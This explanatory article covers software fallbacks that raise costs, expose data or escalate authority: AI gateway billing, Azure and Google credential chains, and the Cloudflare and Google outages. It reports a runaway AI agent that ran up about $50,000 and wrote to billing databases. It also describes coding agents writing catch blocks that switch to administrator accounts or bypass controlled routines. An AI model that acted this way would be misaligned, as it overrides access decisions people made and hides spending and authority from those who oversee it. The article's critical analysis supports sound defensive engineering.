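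GloriaMundo's *Bring Your Own Key (BYOK)* documents the opposite choice. If OpenRouter rejects the customer's key during an automated workflow, the workflow stops with an error instead of using GloriaMundo's own credits. The customer can then fix the key or choose to change who pays by removing it, which makes later requests use those credits.

The effect on price depends on the customer's terms. A customer using free credits starts paying the full rate when the fallback switches to the gateway's key. The switch can also change how the provider treats the data, because the request arrives under the gateway company's agreement instead of the customer's. Vercel mentions staying within a provider agreement as one reason to turn the fallback off. If a customer has turned on zero data retention, under which providers keep no copy of the data, Vercel limits the fallback to keys that qualify.

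### Subscriptions and metered billing

A subscription keeps costs predictable until the user reaches its limit. After that, the service can refuse further requests until the allowance renews, or continue and charge by the token. Anthropic has offered Claude subscribers an opt-in version of the second arrangement, called extra usage. If it is turned on, an agent working overnight can run up a bill while nobody is watching instead of stopping at the limit.

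Vercel's gateway can also move subscribers onto metered charges, though less obviously. Eligible ChatGPT and Claude subscribers can claim credits for use in their own programs and spend them through the gateway with their own key. If the provider refused requests once the credits ran out, the gateway would by default retry them with Vercel's keys, and the customer would pay for each one. Restricting the gateway to a single provider doesn't prevent this, because Vercel has its own keys for that provider. Vercel warns that a request can succeed without using the subscriber's credits, and advises checking both the gateway's logs and the provider's billing page.

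Claude Code can charge an unexpected account even when nothing has failed. A developer can log in with a subscription or use an API key, which Anthropic bills by the token. If the environment variable `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` (a value stored in the computer's settings for programs to read) contains a key, Claude Code uses that key instead of the subscription. This is a precedence rule, not a fallback, because it applies even when the subscription works. But like a fallback, it hides which account is charged. A developer who stored the key months ago for another project could pay by the token for work the subscription would have covered. Searching the code for catch blocks wouldn't reveal this, so a reviewer also has to check which credentials are on the machine.

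### What leaves the machine

When a program switches from a local model to a hosted one, it has to send the hosted model everything needed for the answer, including the developer's instructions, the user's text, and any accompanying document or image. This applies to Google's hybrid apps, which can switch from a model on the phone to one in the cloud, and to any similar fallback that an agent writes itself. The provider also learns which account made the request and when. Other files stay on the machine unless the program includes their contents in the request.

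When a program switches models during a conversation, it usually has to send the earlier messages too, because the new model has no record of them. If a local model fails on the tenth message, the hosted model may also receive the first nine, including anything the user wrote expecting it to stay on the machine. A coding agent's history can reveal more than a chat, since it may contain source code from every file the agent has read and the output of every command it has run, which sometimes includes passwords.

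A hosted gateway adds another company to the route, since text passes through it on the way to the model whether or not anything fails. Falling back from a local model to a hosted one through such a gateway therefore exposes the text to at least two outside companies, even if only one appears in the code.

### A loop that cost $50,000

A widely reported case shows how quickly repeated calls can become expensive. *AI risk and resilience* (Mandiant, 2026), a report by Google Cloud's security consultancy, describes an AI agent that reconciled account discrepancies at a global financial-services company. The agent came across a corrupted null value (a marker for missing data), and the tool it used to format the record failed. It kept trying to correct the problem, and in under an hour it made more than 15,000 calls to expensive services and ran up about $50,000 in charges. It also disrupted live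 transactions, because it could write directly to the company's billing databases. No attacker was involved. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers the report for the news site Help Net Security, and *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells the case in detail.

This case is closer to a retry with no limit than to a fallback, since the accounts describe repeated attempts at a correction and no switch to a particular backup service. Churchill says that the agent "failed open", but the tool that failed was a formatter, not a safety check. If every attempt fails and n has no maximum, the sum 1 + p + p² + … grows without end, and the spending stops only when something outside the loop stops it. The agent was looping while it did its job, not running retry code it had written, but a program with the same loop would behave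 the same way.

The company was spending more than $800 a minute, or roughly $3.30 a call. If an alert had reached an engineer after 15 minutes, the bill would already have been about $12,500, and the calls would have continued until the engineer found the agent and shut it down. A hard cap of $500 would have stopped the agent after about 150 calls, in well under a minute.

### Why an alert is not a cap

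Spending alerts arrive after the money is spent, and they can be late. InfoQ (2026) relays a practitioner's warning about AWS budgets, which can automatically block further use. AWS checks these budgets only when its billing data refreshes, so someone with a stolen key could spend for hours before the block took effect. In the incident under discussion, that was long enough to run up the entire $14,000 bill. A call appears in AWS's activity log within minutes, but its cost appears in the billing data about a day later, so alerts based on the number of calls can warn much earlier than alerts based on spending.

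Even a limit described as a cap may not hold. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* reports that an attacker used an Australian consultant's forgotten key to make more than 60,000 requests overnight. The charges passed both his $7 budget and a $1,400 spending cap. They came from theft rather than a fallback, but the same limits would have to stop a runaway program.

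A hard cap has to act before the money is spent. Churchill recommends checking a total budget and a limit on the rate of calls before every paid action, then stopping the agent and contacting a person if the next call would exceed either. The rate limit can catch a fast loop long before it reaches the budget. In code, the budget check might look like this:

```
function paidCall(request) {
  reserve(BUDGET, highestPossibleCost(request))
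  answer = send(request)
  returnUnused(BUDGET, request, answer)
  return answer
}
```

If the remaining budget can't cover the request, `reserve` raises an exception and the program never reaches `send`. The function reserves the highest possible cost because nobody knows in advance how long the model's answer will be. It sets the money aside because a program may make many calls at once. If it only checked the balance, fifty simultaneous calls could all pass the check against the same $5 and each spend it. If `send` fails, the reservation stays in place, which is the cautious choice when the provider might charge for the failed attempt.

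The cap will sometimes block legitimate calls on a busy day. It also works only if the surrounding code doesn't bypass it. If a coding agent later wraps `paidCall` in a broad catch block that tries a second provider, the code will handle running out of budget like any other failure and send the request to that provider. LiteLLM's budget fallbacks do something similar on purpose, though each model on its list still has a cap.

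The same problem can arise between companies. Vercel's budgets don't count what a firm spends through its own provider key, so a firm that wants to limit that spending has to set a cap with the provider. Once the firm reaches that cap, the provider rejects the key. Under Vercel's default settings, the gateway would treat this as a failed request and continue with Vercel's key, spending the firm's credits until they ran out or the firm reached a separate budget at Vercel.

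## How can a fallback gain more authority?

When Vercel's gateway replaces a customer's key with its own, this mainly affects the bill. In other systems, a different credential can also change which files a program can read, alter or delete. A standard library can switch credentials internally, so a program can gain authority through a line of code that has no catch block and doesn't mention a second credential.

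### How a program proves its identity

Before answering a request, a cloud service such as Microsoft's Azure checks who is making it (authentication) and whether that identity is allowed to make it (authorisation). To authenticate on Azure, a program presents a credential to Microsoft Entra ID, the company's identity service, and receives a temporary access token to attach to its requests. The storage service or database then checks what the identity named in the token is allowed to do.

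A program running on Azure can use a managed identity, which belongs to the machine or service it runs on, so nobody has to store a password. An administrator can limit that identity to, say, reading one folder. A laptop has no managed identity, so a developer testing the program there usually logs in with their own account, for example by running `az login` in Azure's command-line tool, the Azure CLI.

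A credential chain lets the same code work in both places. Microsoft's *Credential chains in the Azure Identity library for .NET* explains that the library tries the first identity on a list, moves to the next if it can't get a token, and stops once it gets one. Microsoft's ready-made chain, `DefaultAzureCredential`, has ten entries. The first three are mainly for programs running on servers, and the managed identity is the third. The other seven use a person's account, such as a login saved by a code editor or by the Azure CLI. Nine of the ten are on by default.

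In Python, one line can open a storage account with the whole chain behind it:

```
storage = BlobServiceClient(address, credential=DefaultAzureCredential())
```

The credential chain tries another identity only when authentication fails. If it gets a token but the storage service refuses the request because that identity lacks permission, the program receives an error.

### A developer's login on a production server

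Microsoft's *Authentication best practices with the Azure Identity library for .NET* gives a hypothetical case in which the chain changes a program's authority:

1. A security team requires every program to use a managed identity.
2. A program on an Azure virtual machine does so for months, through `DefaultAzureCredential`.
3. A developer installs the Azure CLI on that machine and runs `az login`, without telling the support team.
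4. A separate change to the Azure configuration makes the managed identity fail silently.
5. The chain skips the managed identity, works down the list and reaches the developer's login.
6. The program starts using the developer's credentials.

The program's privileges may then rise or fall. If the managed identity could read only one folder and the developer administers the whole storage account, a bug in the program could now delete everything in the account. If the developer has less access than the managed identity had, some requests will fail, and somebody will probably investigate. A rise in privileges is harder to notice because everything still works.

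The storage service's access log, if the firm keeps one, would show the developer reading files at all hours. The program's own log may show none of this, because the identity library records the steps of the chain only if someone has turned on its logging. Microsoft's *Credential chains in the Azure Identity library for Python* includes a sample log in which four identities fail and the Azure CLI login succeeds. Microsoft warns that this level of logging can reveal sensitive details, such as the developer's account identifier, which gives operators a reason to leave it off in production.

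Microsoft doesn't say how often this happens, but a rule in the library makes it less likely. According to Microsoft, if a token request can be made with an identity meant for servers but no token comes back, the chain stops with an exception. The chain moves on only if the identity seems to be unavailable, so the fifth step can happen only if the managed identity seems to be unavailable.

In Microsoft's sample log for .NET, the managed identity counts as unavailable because the local address that issues its tokens didn't respond. By default, `DefaultAzureCredential` makes only one attempt with the managed identity and gives up after a short wait. One unanswered request might therefore be enough to make it fall back to a developer's login, if there is one on the machine.

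### One fixed credential in production

Microsoft's remedy is to name a single credential in production and keep the chain for developers' own computers. Simplified, its code looks like this:

```
if (runningInProduction) {
  credential = ManagedIdentityCredential()
} else {
  credential = chainOf(VisualStudioLogin, AzureCliLogin, PowerShellLogin)
}
```

If the managed identity fails, the program now gets an error instead of falling back to the developer's account. When used on its own, `ManagedIdentityCredential` retries up to five times by default before returning that error. The first wait is 0.8 seconds, and each later wait is longer. If each wait is double the last, the five waits total about 25 seconds.

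An operator can get the same result without changing the code by setting the environment variable `AZURE_TOKEN_CREDENTIALS` to `ManagedIdentityCredential`. Setting it to `prod` removes only the developers' logins and leaves three identities in the chain. If somebody forgets to set the variable on a new server, the code uses the full chain again, unless it also uses an option that raises an error when the variable is missing.

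A fixed credential prevents the program from switching identities, but it doesn't limit the permissions of the chosen identity. If an administrator has given the managed identity control of the whole storage account, the program has that control every time it runs.

Microsoft has also removed the chain as a default from some of its other tools, including Semantic Kernel, its toolkit for building programs on language models. Semantic Kernel used to fall back to `DefaultAzureCredential` when a Python program supplied no credential. One reason given for the change in Microsoft's *Azure Authentication Changes in Semantic Kernel Python* (2025) is that such a broad fallback can hide configuration mistakes. Without a credential, the program now stops at startup with an error saying that one is needed. A coding agent told to clear that error could restore the old behaviour by passing in `DefaultAzureCredential`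 explicitly.

Aspire, a Microsoft toolkit for applications made of several services, changed its default in version 13.2. Its Azure components previously used the full chain. Aspire's *Default Azure credential* describes the new rules:

- If `AZURE_TOKEN_CREDENTIALS` is set, Aspire follows it. Aspire sets the variable to `ManagedIdentityCredential` itself when it deploys to two common Azure hosting services.
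- If that variable is missing but `AZURE_CLIENT_ID` is present, Aspire concludes that the program is running in Azure and uses the managed identity alone.
- If both are missing, Aspire assumes that it is on a developer's machine and tries only developers' logins.

Aspire lists this as a breaking change, since programs that relied on another identity in Azure will stop working until someone configures that identity. Under the last rule, if someone sets up an Azure virtual machine by hand and sets neither variable, Aspire would treat the machine as a laptop and skip the managed identity. The program would then run as the developer from the first day if the machine has a developer login, and otherwise it would fail, which is safer.

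### Google's chain puts the developer first

According to Google Cloud, its equivalent, Application Default Credentials, checks three places in order: a credential file named in an environment variable, a login that a developer has saved with a particular command, and the service account attached to the machine. A service account is an identity for a program, much like Azure's managed identity. Google prefers the attached service account for production, although the chain checks it last. The documentation says that the order is unrelated to merit.

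Microsoft's case requires both a developer's login and a failed managed identity. On Google Cloud, the saved login is enough if it is in the home folder of the account that runs the program. The chain then never reaches the service account, even if that account works. This is a precedence rule, like the one that makes Claude Code use an API key instead of a subscription, so breaking the service account in a test won't reveal it.

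The accident is less likely on Google Cloud because the credential chain doesn't use an ordinary login to Google's command-line tool. The developer has to run a separate command, `gcloud auth application-default login`, whereas on Azure a plain `az login` is enough. By default, the tokens from the Google command have a scope that covers all of Google Cloud, so they are limited only by the developer's own permissions, which for a senior engineer could cover nearly everything.

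Amazon's chain also stops at the first valid credentials it finds. AWS says the chain differs between its libraries for different programming languages, so a team that has a coding agent translate a program from Python to Java should check again which identity the new program uses.

### A default secret for a missing setting

Agents can also write fallbacks that gain authority without any help from a library. A program usually reads its passwords and keys from settings on the machine where it runs. If a setting is missing, the program may crash at startup, and a default value stops the crash:

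```
signingKey = setting("SIGNING_KEY") or "change-me"
```

Suppose a website uses this key to sign the cookie that proves a visitor has logged in. If the real key is missing, anyone who has read the source code can sign a cookie that names the site's administrator. The program's own permissions stay the same, but a stranger can now get any user's permissions. The stranger's visits would look like the administrator's in the access log, and the startup log would show nothing unusual.

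The default could also be a working password for a database or a paid service. The program then gains all the access that account has, which may be broad if the developer pasted in a personal key while testing. Failing fast would avoid both problems, but the site wouldn't start until somebody supplied the setting.

### An administrator account behind a restricted one

```
try {
  rows = query(REPORTS_ACCOUNT, request)
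} catch (AccessDenied) {
  rows = query(ADMIN_ACCOUNT, request)
}
```

A firm's weekly report might use an account that can read only certain tables in the database. If a manager withdraws its access to the salary table, the next report could still contain the salaries because the fallback has permission to read and change every table. If the request includes text typed by a user, an attacker who inserts a command into that text could now delete records as well as read them.

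The program's log shows a report that ran successfully. If the database logs refusals, its log shows a refused query from the reports account, followed a moment later by the same query from the administrator account. That pair of entries is distinctive and worth searching for.

The catch block uses the administrator's account only when the database has refused the request from the reports account. Narrow catch blocks like this are usually safer than broad ones, but this one bypasses the database's access control. An agent could easily write it when asked to fix a permission error in the report, if both accounts are in the settings file. The proper fix is for someone to decide whether the reports account should have access to the table, but the agent may have no way to ask.

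### Certificate checks switched off after an error

A web server proves its identity with a certificate, a file signed by an organisation that the user's computer already trusts. The computer's check of this certificate can fail because the certificate has expired or because another machine is pretending to be the server.

```
try {
  reply = fetch(address, token)
} catch (CertificateError) {
  reply = fetch(address, token, verify = false)
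}
```

The second call accepts any certificate. The program uses the same credential as before, so strictly, a control has failed open and the program hasn't gained authority. But the call sends the token to whichever machine answers. An impostor could keep the token, do everything it permits, and send back a false reply. The program's log records a successful request, perhaps with a library warning that the connection wasn't verified.

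Models can leave this setting alone even when it appears in the code they are given. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025) describes a programmer who wanted to remove stray characters from a web address, in code that already had certificate checks turned off. None of the language models tested mentioned the risk. This is only one question, the models are now old, and the programmer hadn't asked about security. Still, the example fairly represents a common situation in which the person and the model are both working on a different bug.

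### How often these forms appear in AI-written code

*Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler, 2025) is one of several studies that have counted hard-coded credentials. It tested five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4, on 4,442 Java programming tasks and scanned the results for defects. Hard-coded credentials made up between 10% and 30% of each model's security vulnerabilities, and missing certificate checks made up between 0% and 4%.

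Each model's code had only 67 to 141 vulnerabilities, so these percentages work out to 12 to 29 hard-coded credentials per model, or fewer than one for every 150 tasks, and at most five missing certificate checks. But many of the tasks were short exercises that would seldom need a password or a network connection, so the rate in working software could be much higher.

Later papers also find many hard-coded credentials. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) found that they made up 7.2% of the weaknesses in AI-written Python and 27.8% of those in Java. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), a scanner reported 5,199 hard-coded credentials in one model's Java and 784 in the human-written Java. Code from another model, Qwen, had a smaller excess over the human code.

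*AI Code in the Wild* (2025), however, found that problems with access control and permissions made up only 9.6% of the flaws introduced by AI, and that most flaws came from mistakes such as failing to check input or using a risky function.

None of these figures measures fallbacks. A scanner that reports a hard-coded password counts it whether the program uses it every time or only when a setting is missing. Administrator fallbacks are even harder to count with a scanner, because the code in the example above is dangerous only if one account has more permissions than the other, and those permissions are stored in the database. The studies make it plausible that agents write default secrets fairly often, but they provide very little evidence about the other forms.

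### A direct call that skips a controlled routine

Programs often have an official routine for a sensitive action. A shop's `refund` routine, for instance, might check that the amount is under a limit and write an entry in an audit log before changing the order.

```
try {
  refund(order, amount)
} catch (error) {
  database.update(order, refunded = amount)
}
```

The fallback uses the same database credential, so a reviewer who compares credentials will see no difference. But the limit no longer applies, so if `refund` raised the exception because the amount was too high, the fallback pays the refund anyway. The audit log has no entry for the refund because the routine that writes the entries never finished.

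A published example of this form comes from a computer game. Shi, Yuan and Liu (2026), in *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks*, built a system in which a language model writes small programs, called skills, to control a character in Minecraft. The system provides a routine named `mineBlock` for digging. One skill, `ensureFlint`, had to dig up gravel to get flint. It used `mineBlock` if the routine was available, and otherwise walked to the gravel and called the lower-level command `bot.dig` directly. Reduced to its outline, the code was:

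```
if (available(mineBlock)) {
  mineBlock("gravel")
} else {
  walkTo(gravel)
  bot.dig(gravel)
}
```

The skill failed with messages such as "Invalid token". Because the fallback had bypassed the official routine, the failure didn't reach the planner, which decides what the system does next. A language model diagnosed the fault and recommended that the skill "fail loudly rather than naive fallback". The repaired version removes the walking and digging and raises an error if `mineBlock` isn't available. The code that calls the skill now reports the error and raises it again, so the planner can respond.

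The fallback broke an agreement about how failures get reported. It didn't break an access rule, because the system's repair prompt lists `bot.dig` among the commands that skills may use. The stakes were low here, but the same structure would matter much more around a routine that protects money or medical records.

The system diagnoses a skill when a task fails, so it found this fault only because the fallback failed too. If `bot.dig` had worked, the character would have got its flint and there would have been no failure to diagnose. The system also reorganises skills after a success, but those changes are meant to preserve what the code does, so the bypass would probably have stayed.

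### Refusals and outages

A reply of "access denied" is a decision. Somebody, or a rule that somebody wrote, has determined that this identity may not do this thing. A timeout contains no decision, since the request may never have reached the part of the service that makes them. A program that responds to "access denied" by trying a stronger credential overrides the decision. A program that responds to a timeout by asking another copy of the service, with the same credential, overrides nobody:

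```
try {
  return read(MAIN_COPY, file, REPORTS_ACCOUNT)
} catch (Timeout) {
  return read(SECOND_COPY, file, REPORTS_ACCOUNT)
}
```

If the reports account isn't allowed to see the file, the exception passes through this block to the caller. Both copies have to enforce the same permissions, or the second could release a file that the first would have refused.

An outage doesn't justify using a stronger credential. If the reports account can't log in because the identity service is down, the report itself hasn't been forbidden, but nobody has approved running it as an administrator.

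Web services report failures with numbered codes, which help a program to tell the cases apart, though not perfectly:

| Response | Usual meaning | Has somebody decided? |
|---|---|---|
| 401 Unauthorised | The service doesn't accept the credential | Perhaps: the key may have expired, or someone may have revoked it |
| 403 Forbidden | The identity may not do this | Yes |
| 404 Not found | The item doesn't exist, or this identity may not know that it does | Unclear |
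| 429 Too many requests | The caller has exceeded a limit | Yes, though the refusal is often temporary |
| 503 Unavailable, or a timeout | The service is overloaded or down | No |

When the code leaves it unclear whether a failure is a refusal, treating the failure as a refusal is safer. If that is wrong, somebody has to read an error message. A refusal can itself be a mistake, as when an administrator removes a permission by accident, but the program can't detect that, and the administrator can restore the permission.

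Azure's chain makes a similar distinction for identities meant for servers, but not for developers' logins. Since version 1.10.1 of the .NET library, the chain has moved on to the next developer tool after any error. Microsoft explains that this lets the library try every login on the machine. If a firm has blocked the account saved in one tool, the chain moves on to the next tool, where the developer may have logged in with a different account.

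A credential may be missing because someone removed it deliberately. For example, an administrator might detach a misbehaving program's managed identity from the server to cut off its access. The program might not distinguish a removed identity from one that never existed, in which case the chain would continue down the list to the developer's login.

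## When should a program fall back, and when should it stop?

When a program's request is refused, it should normally stop and report the refusal. Deciding what to do after an outage or crash is harder, because nobody has forbidden the request and stopping can also do harm. For example, if a shop's website stops whenever one part fails, customers can't buy anything. Amazon's engineers have published advice against fallbacks and advice on keeping programs running when parts fail, and the two conflict less than they first appear to.

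### The case against fallbacks

In his article for AWS, Gabrielson raises five objections to using a fallback to handle critical failures, meaning those that prevent a service from producing anything useful.

Fallbacks are hard to test because a simulated failure may not match a real one. For instance, a request for memory usually fails when the whole machine is short of it, and it is hard to create that shortage at the moment the fallback runs. Testing is even harder with many machines. Ten services that can each be up or down have 1,024 possible combinations, and there are more if services can also be slow.

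A fallback improves the odds of getting a result, but it can also fail. Gabrielson writes that Amazon usually gains more by making the primary path reliable.

Fallbacks often make an outage wider and longer, for example by adding load. Even logging errors can do this. If every request suddenly fails, the program may spend most of its time writing error messages to disk, and a slow or full disk can crash it. Cloudflare (2025), whose network carries and filters traffic for many websites, describes a similar effect during an outage that November. Its debugging systems used so much processing power adding details to every unhandled error that responses slowed down.

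Gabrielson's other two objections are that a backup path usually has a drawback and that a bug in it can go unnoticed for years. The drawback also comes at a bad time. If a program falls back to memory on a slower drive, it slows down when the customer's machine is already struggling, and other programs may be competing for the same drive.

The objections about testing and hidden bugs apply to any code that seldom runs, including code that stops a program cleanly. The risk of a wider outage carries more weight, because it can make a fallback worse than having none. Suppose a fallback works with probability q when the program needs it. If it works, it brings a benefit B. If it fails, it adds harm H to the failure that was already happening. The fallback is then worth having only if:

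qB > (1 − q)H

If the added harm would be 100 times the benefit, the fallback has to work more than 99% of the time. The chance that the primary path fails isn't in the formula because it multiplies both sides. A dangerous fallback therefore isn't justified just because the program will rarely need it.

### The Amazon outage of about 2001

The shipping-speed fallback that brought down Amazon's website began with a shortage of capacity. Some pages listed 25 or more products, each with its own speed, and the supply-chain database couldn't keep up with the queries. The team therefore added the caches, along with a fallback to the database. In outline, the code was:

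```
if (cacheIsWorking) {
  speed = askCache(product)
} else {
  speed = askDatabase(product)
}
```

When the caches failed together, the database locked up under the load. Every web server process was stuck waiting for it, so the servers couldn't serve any pages, and the fulfilment centres that shared the database stopped too.

Without the fallback, customers would only have seen pages with no shipping speeds. The team had added the caches because the database couldn't handle the full load, so the fallback was almost certain to fail if it had to replace all of them at once. Gabrielson calls the thinking behind the fallback illogical. If the database was more reliable than the caches, the site didn't need caches, and if the team was afraid of too much load on the database, it shouldn't have kept code that would overload it.

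### What Amazon does instead

Amazon now prefers to improve the primary path, for instance by moving to a more reliable database instead of writing code that switches between two. Another option is to return the error and let the caller handle it. AWS's client tools already retry failed calls, so the services they call often need no backup path.

A service can also get what it needs before anything fails. AWS sends temporary credentials in advance to the machines it rents out, and they stay valid for many hours. If the delivery system breaks down, programs on those machines can keep using the credentials they have through a short disruption. With a credential chain, they might switch to a second identity instead.

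If a backup path is essential, Gabrielson recommends running it all the time alongside the primary path. For example, a service might get an answer to a request from each path and choose one at random, to make sure that both work.

This is expensive if the backup path charges per request. In the summariser example, sending all 10,000 daily documents to all three models would cost $1,110 a day instead of $13. A cheaper version would send one document in a hundred to the large model as well, for an extra $10 a day. It would soon reveal an expired key or a change in price, though not whether the path could carry the full load. It would also send 100 documents a day to an outside company. The firm would have to accept the bill and the disclosure during normal operation, whereas it may not think about either until an outage if the fallback is unused.

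### The case for backup paths

The delivery company DoorDash deliberately added a fallback whose design avoids most of Gabrielson's objections. Gjoni (2022) explains in *Improving Fault Tolerance with RPC Fallbacks in DoorDash’s Microservices* that DoorDash's app gets its text in each user's language from a translation service. The engineers already used retries and ran several copies of the service, but neither helps if the network link is down or every copy has the same bug.

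They therefore had the translation service regularly save its responses as files in Amazon S3, a file-storage service. If a request still fails after the retries, the program reads the saved file instead. The saved text is either identical to the live version or slightly out of date.

Gjoni requires a backup path to be independent of the primary path. If two independent paths each work 90% of the time, both fail only 1% of the time, so at least one works 99% of the time. The gain is smaller without independence. For example, if the backup failed in half the cases where the primary failed, at least one would work 95% of the time.

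Amazon's web servers fell back to the part of the system least able to take extra load, whereas DoorDash's programs fall back to files prepared in advance and kept on storage that can handle heavy traffic. The text in those files is also unlikely to be secret, since the app shows it to users. DoorDash can make the backup path the primary one without reinstalling any software. This gives its engineers a way to test the backup path, although Gjoni presents the switch as a tool for long incidents.

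He also wants the backup to be "transparent to the sender", so that the program requesting a translation doesn't need to track its source. That is reasonable for translations, but in the summariser it would be a silent fallback. Whoever pays for the model needs to know which one wrote the summary, even if the code requesting it doesn't need that information.

In its guidance on graceful degradation, AWS advises engineers to identify a component's core function and keep it working with old data, substitute data or no data. For payments, the core function may be keeping the accounts consistent, so the system should complete every step of a transaction or none of them. A program writing a batch of records can continue after one fails if it reports the failure or queues the record for another attempt. A program that reads its settings from a central store can keep a default copy in case the store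 is unavailable.

The default copy is a fallback by Gabrielson's definition, but on the same page AWS advises engineers to avoid fallbacks in general and lists his article as further reading. The two pieces of advice conflict less than they seem to, because Gabrielson is writing about failures that leave a service unable to do its job, and the AWS guidance is about designing programs so that fewer failures do this. By either standard, Amazon should have left out the shipping speeds in 2001.

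AWS also wants the code that runs after a failure to be well tested and much simpler than the primary path. Leaving a box off a page easily meets that standard. Default settings need more care because they can go out of date and some can be dangerous. A default password could let a stranger in, which is more serious than a default timeout being a few seconds too short.

### The security case for refusing

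*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for keeping stored information from people who shouldn't have it (reproduced in *CSE 127*, Levchenko's 2017 lecture slides on computer security). One of them, fail-safe defaults, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". The program refuses access unless it finds a reason to grant it.

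Their argument depends on which mistakes people notice. A programmer who leaves a name off a list of permitted users will probably hear about it, because that person can't get in. Leaving a name off a list of banned users lets the person in, and nobody complains. Escalating fallbacks hide mistakes in the same way. If a missing permission stops the weekly report, somebody asks why, but if the program uses an administrator's account instead, the report arrives on time and nobody asks.

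Another of the principles is least privilege, which means a program should run with only the privileges it needs for its job. A program that keeps an administrator's key for emergencies breaks this principle even if it never uses the key, because an attacker who takes over the program also gets the key.

According to Secure Code Warrior, OWASP's 2025 category on mishandled exceptional conditions covers programs that don't prevent an unusual situation, don't notice it, or respond badly to it. MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses lists 24 under this category, including failing open, catching every kind of exception in a single block, and detecting an error without acting on it. The summariser's empty catch blocks are examples of the last two.

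But MITRE's list also includes uncaught exceptions and attempts to use a missing value, both of which usually make a program crash. Since the category covers both programs that let everybody in and programs that crash because nobody planned for an error, it doesn't support a general preference for stopping. Three large outages in 2025 began with crashes caused by unhandled errors.

### The 2025 outages and the case for failing open

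On 12 June 2025, Google Cloud's services began returning errors around the world. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a customer's status page, reproduces Google's report. Google checks that each request is authorised and within limits such as quotas, which cap how much of a service a customer can use. A program called Service Control does some of these checks. Two weeks before the errors began, Google had added a new quota check to it, region by region, but the new code didn't run until somebody created a policy that needed it.

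On 12 June somebody added a policy that contained blank fields by mistake, and it reached every region within seconds. The new code had no error handling for a blank field, so Service Control crashed, restarted and crashed again. Engineers finished switching off the faulty code within 40 minutes. One large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover, because the restarting copies of Service Control all accessed the same database table without randomised delays.

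Google said it would divide Service Control into separate parts that fail open, so that requests can continue when one check breaks. It also promised to spread global data gradually, put changes to critical programs behind switches that are off by default, and add randomised delays. Failing open is sensible for a broken quota check when the alternative is to refuse honest customers everywhere, but it would be a bad policy for checking whether a caller may read a file. Google didn't specify which checks would fail open.

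In Cloudflare's outage on 18 November 2025, two versions of its software met the same fault and failed differently. A change to database permissions more than doubled the number of entries in a file used for detecting bots, pushing it past a limit of 200. The newer version crashed and returned errors, while the older one kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Customers who blocked suspected bots therefore turned away many real people, but those who didn't use the scores noticed nothing. According to Cloudflare, the older version's failure had the smaller impact. Continuing was better overall, but zero was a poor default because it looked like a real score and marked everyone as a bot.

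On 5 December, Cloudflare's staff turned off an internal testing tool using a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a rule that causes problems. They had never used the switch on a rule of that type. The software skipped the rule, then looked for the results the rule would have produced, and raised an exception. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who account for roughly 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the error had been in the code for many years. Gabrielson's warning about seldom-used code evidently applies to safety controls as well as fallbacks.

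Cloudflare promised to replace "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic" in its critical systems. If a configuration file was damaged, the software would record the error, then use a known good state or pass traffic without scoring it. Some services would probably let customers choose between failing open and failing closed. In May, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced that the work was complete and described a more careful order of preference. The software uses the last good configuration where it can, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". Where it can't, it fails open or closed, depending on whether reduced service is better than none. The bot-detection software would fail open.

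These reports probably understate the harm from failing open. A crash that takes down thousands of websites is public within minutes, and the company has to explain it. But if a filter stops working for an afternoon and lets bots through, few people may notice, for the reason Saltzer and Schroeder gave in 1975.

### A rule about permission

Under one possible rule, a program may lower the quality of its results without permission, but needs prior permission to raise costs, send data to more places or use more authority. That permission should come from whoever is responsible for the budget, the data or the account. A coding agent can't grant it by writing the fallback, and a reviewer who approves the code without noticing the fallback hasn't granted it either.

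Under this rule, the summariser could leave out a summary when the firm's server fails, but it couldn't use the hosted models until somebody had agreed to the prices, the provider and the keys. An Azure program would stop rather than use a developer's login. DoorDash's fallback is acceptable because its engineers chose the storage provider and began uploading the files in advance.

Cloudflare's idea of letting customers choose also fits, since a shop knows better than Cloudflare whether it would rather let in some bots or turn away all its visitors. Google's quotas are a less clear case. Google can waive a limit that protects its own machines, but a customer might rely on a quota to limit a bill. If Google chooses to let requests through when the quota check fails, a runaway program could spend the customer's money beyond that limit.

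A fallback can be unsafe even if someone has approved it. Amazon's team wrote its fallback deliberately, and a manager would probably have approved it. Someone also has to check that the backup path can handle the load.

Letting a program return lower-quality results also causes trouble. Cloudflare's zero scores were such results, and they kept people out of websites. A lower-quality result is safe only if the person or program using it can tell that something is missing. Customers can still shop from a page without recommendations, but a program that receives a score of zero will act on it.

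### Emergency administrator access

Sometimes people need more authority because something has failed. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the company's plan after two outages, describes "break glass" procedures that let certain people raise their own privileges during a serious incident. In both outages, Cloudflare's security systems kept staff from tools they needed, which delayed the repair. Only a handful of people could use the emergency routes, which reached few tools. By May 2026, Cloudflare had built backup authorisation routes for 18 key services, and more than 200 employees had taken part in a drill.

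This satisfies the rule because the company decided in advance who could use the routes and in what circumstances. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit. Outsiders can't come in through it, and people inside may use it only in an emergency. An administrator's key in a catch block lacks the second restriction, because the program uses it after any error the block catches, even a routine one.

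Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that people must follow before they get access, which gives somebody a chance to judge whether they need it. If a catch block obtains the access automatically, nobody gets that chance. An engineer's permission to use emergency access therefore shouldn't extend to the programs the engineer runs. A program that is stuck can report the problem and ask for help. It also makes sense for emergency access to expire after a few hours and leave a record that somebody else reads.

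Permission to use an emergency route doesn't guarantee that it will work. *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025) describes an emergency override for disconnecting WARP, Cloudflare's software for connecting devices to its network. The override failed during the outage because it depended on the same data store as the services that had broken.

### A safety alarm on a paid channel

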